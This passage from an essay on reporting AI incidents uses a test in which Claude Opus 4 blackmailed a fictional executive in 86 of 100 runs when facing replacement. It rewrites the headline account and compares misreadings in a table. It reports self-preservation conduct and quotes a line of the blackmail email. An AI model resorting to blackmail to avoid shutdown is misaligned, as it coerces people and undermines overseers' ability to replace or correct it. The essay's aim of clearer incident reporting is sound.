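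All four answers can be true at once. Someone who blames the instructions and someone who blames the training may be comparing the incident with different cases. A reporter who names a single cause has chosen one of these comparisons, and readers can't tell which one unless the report includes the comparison case.

### Lessons from weather forecasts and a warehouse fire

Research on weather forecasts, though it did not involve AI, suggests that writers should specify what a percentage in an incident report refers to. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues reported asking people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. It means that rain falls after three in ten such forecasts, but New York was the only city where most people chose this answer. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the answer that it would rain 30% of the time. The forecast leaves out what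 the 30% is a percentage of, as does the claim "Claude resorts to blackmail 86% of the time", which could be corrected to "Claude resorted to blackmail in 86 of 100 runs of one test".

In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson.

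If the same is true of AI incidents, a reporter who writes only that Claude doesn't want anything will do little to weaken the idea that it wanted to survive. Readers would need another explanation, for example that it used blackmail in runs where it faced replacement but not in the control runs. The parallel is imperfect because whether a model wants something, unlike whether a closet was empty, depends partly on what "want" means.

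### One report in four versions

The following account is invented but resembles many headlines. Its figure comes from the runs in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement and had no assigned goal.

> The AI model Claude Opus 4 found out that an executive planned to shut it down, and it wanted to survive. It decided to blackmail him 86% of the time.

The first rewrite only removes the mental verbs:

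> The AI model Claude Opus 4 received emails about an executive's plan to shut it down. Its output included a blackmail message to him in 86% of cases.

The second keeps the mental verbs and adds the missing facts:

> In a test, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 handle email at a fictional company. It could read every message and send its own without approval. The researchers did not give it a goal or tell it to blackmail anyone. It blackmailed the executive in charge in 86 of 100 runs when it had information that a newer system would replace it that day, and in none of 100 runs when it had information that it would stay. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the test to make blackmail more likely, and had left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement.

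The third makes both changes. It keeps the new facts but replaces the two sentences about what the model wanted, decided and knew:

> In 100 runs, the AI system received emails saying that a newer system would replace it that day, and in 86 of those runs it sent the executive in charge a blackmail message. In another 100 runs, the emails confirmed that it would stay, and it sent no blackmail messages.

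The table lists six misreadings of the original account and shows whether each rewrite still allows them. The entries are judgements about what each text rules out, not experimental results.

| Misreading | Verbs removed | Facts added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody told Claude to use blackmail | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude blackmails people in 86% of everyday uses | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
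| Claude blackmails anyone whose secrets it learns | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Researchers established that Claude wants to survive | Less likely | Open | Less likely |
| The result means nothing, because researchers arranged it | Open | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |
| Today's Claude models do the same | Open | Open | Open |

Removing verbs such as "wanted" helps only with the fourth misreading, and it may encourage the first, because a replacement such as "output" can suggest a program that ran as somebody wrote it. Adding the missing facts prevents the first three misreadings, but not the fourth if the reporter still writes that Claude wanted to survive.

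The fifth misreading is the hardest to prevent, because an honest report has to include the fact that encourages it. The control runs help, since they used the same fictional company and the same affair but ended without blackmail. A reader can still correctly object that real offices offer an agent more options than the test did.

None of the rewrites deals with the last misreading. Newer Claude models score zero on the blackmail test, so anyone who retells the story today should include the date and mention the newer scores.

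Even the third rewrite implies intention, because blackmail is deliberate by definition. A reporter who wants readers to judge the intention for themselves can quote the email. In an early version of the test, Claude told the executive to cancel the shutdown, "and this information remains confidential".

Researchers could use the four texts, which combine two wordings with two amounts of fact, in an experiment. They would randomly give each reader one text and then ask about a case that none of the texts covers, such as how often Claude Opus 4 used blackmail after it was told not to. With about 800 readers, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.2) of the facts or of the verbs. They would need about four times as many readers to detect a difference of the same size in how much removing the verbs helps readers with and without the facts.

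Many people will see only the headline, which has no room for six sentences. The comparison case is probably the best fact to keep, because it rules out a general habit of blackmail and suggests what triggered it. The headline could read, "In a staged test, Claude blackmailed an executive in 86 of 100 runs when it faced replacement, and in none when no replacement was planned."
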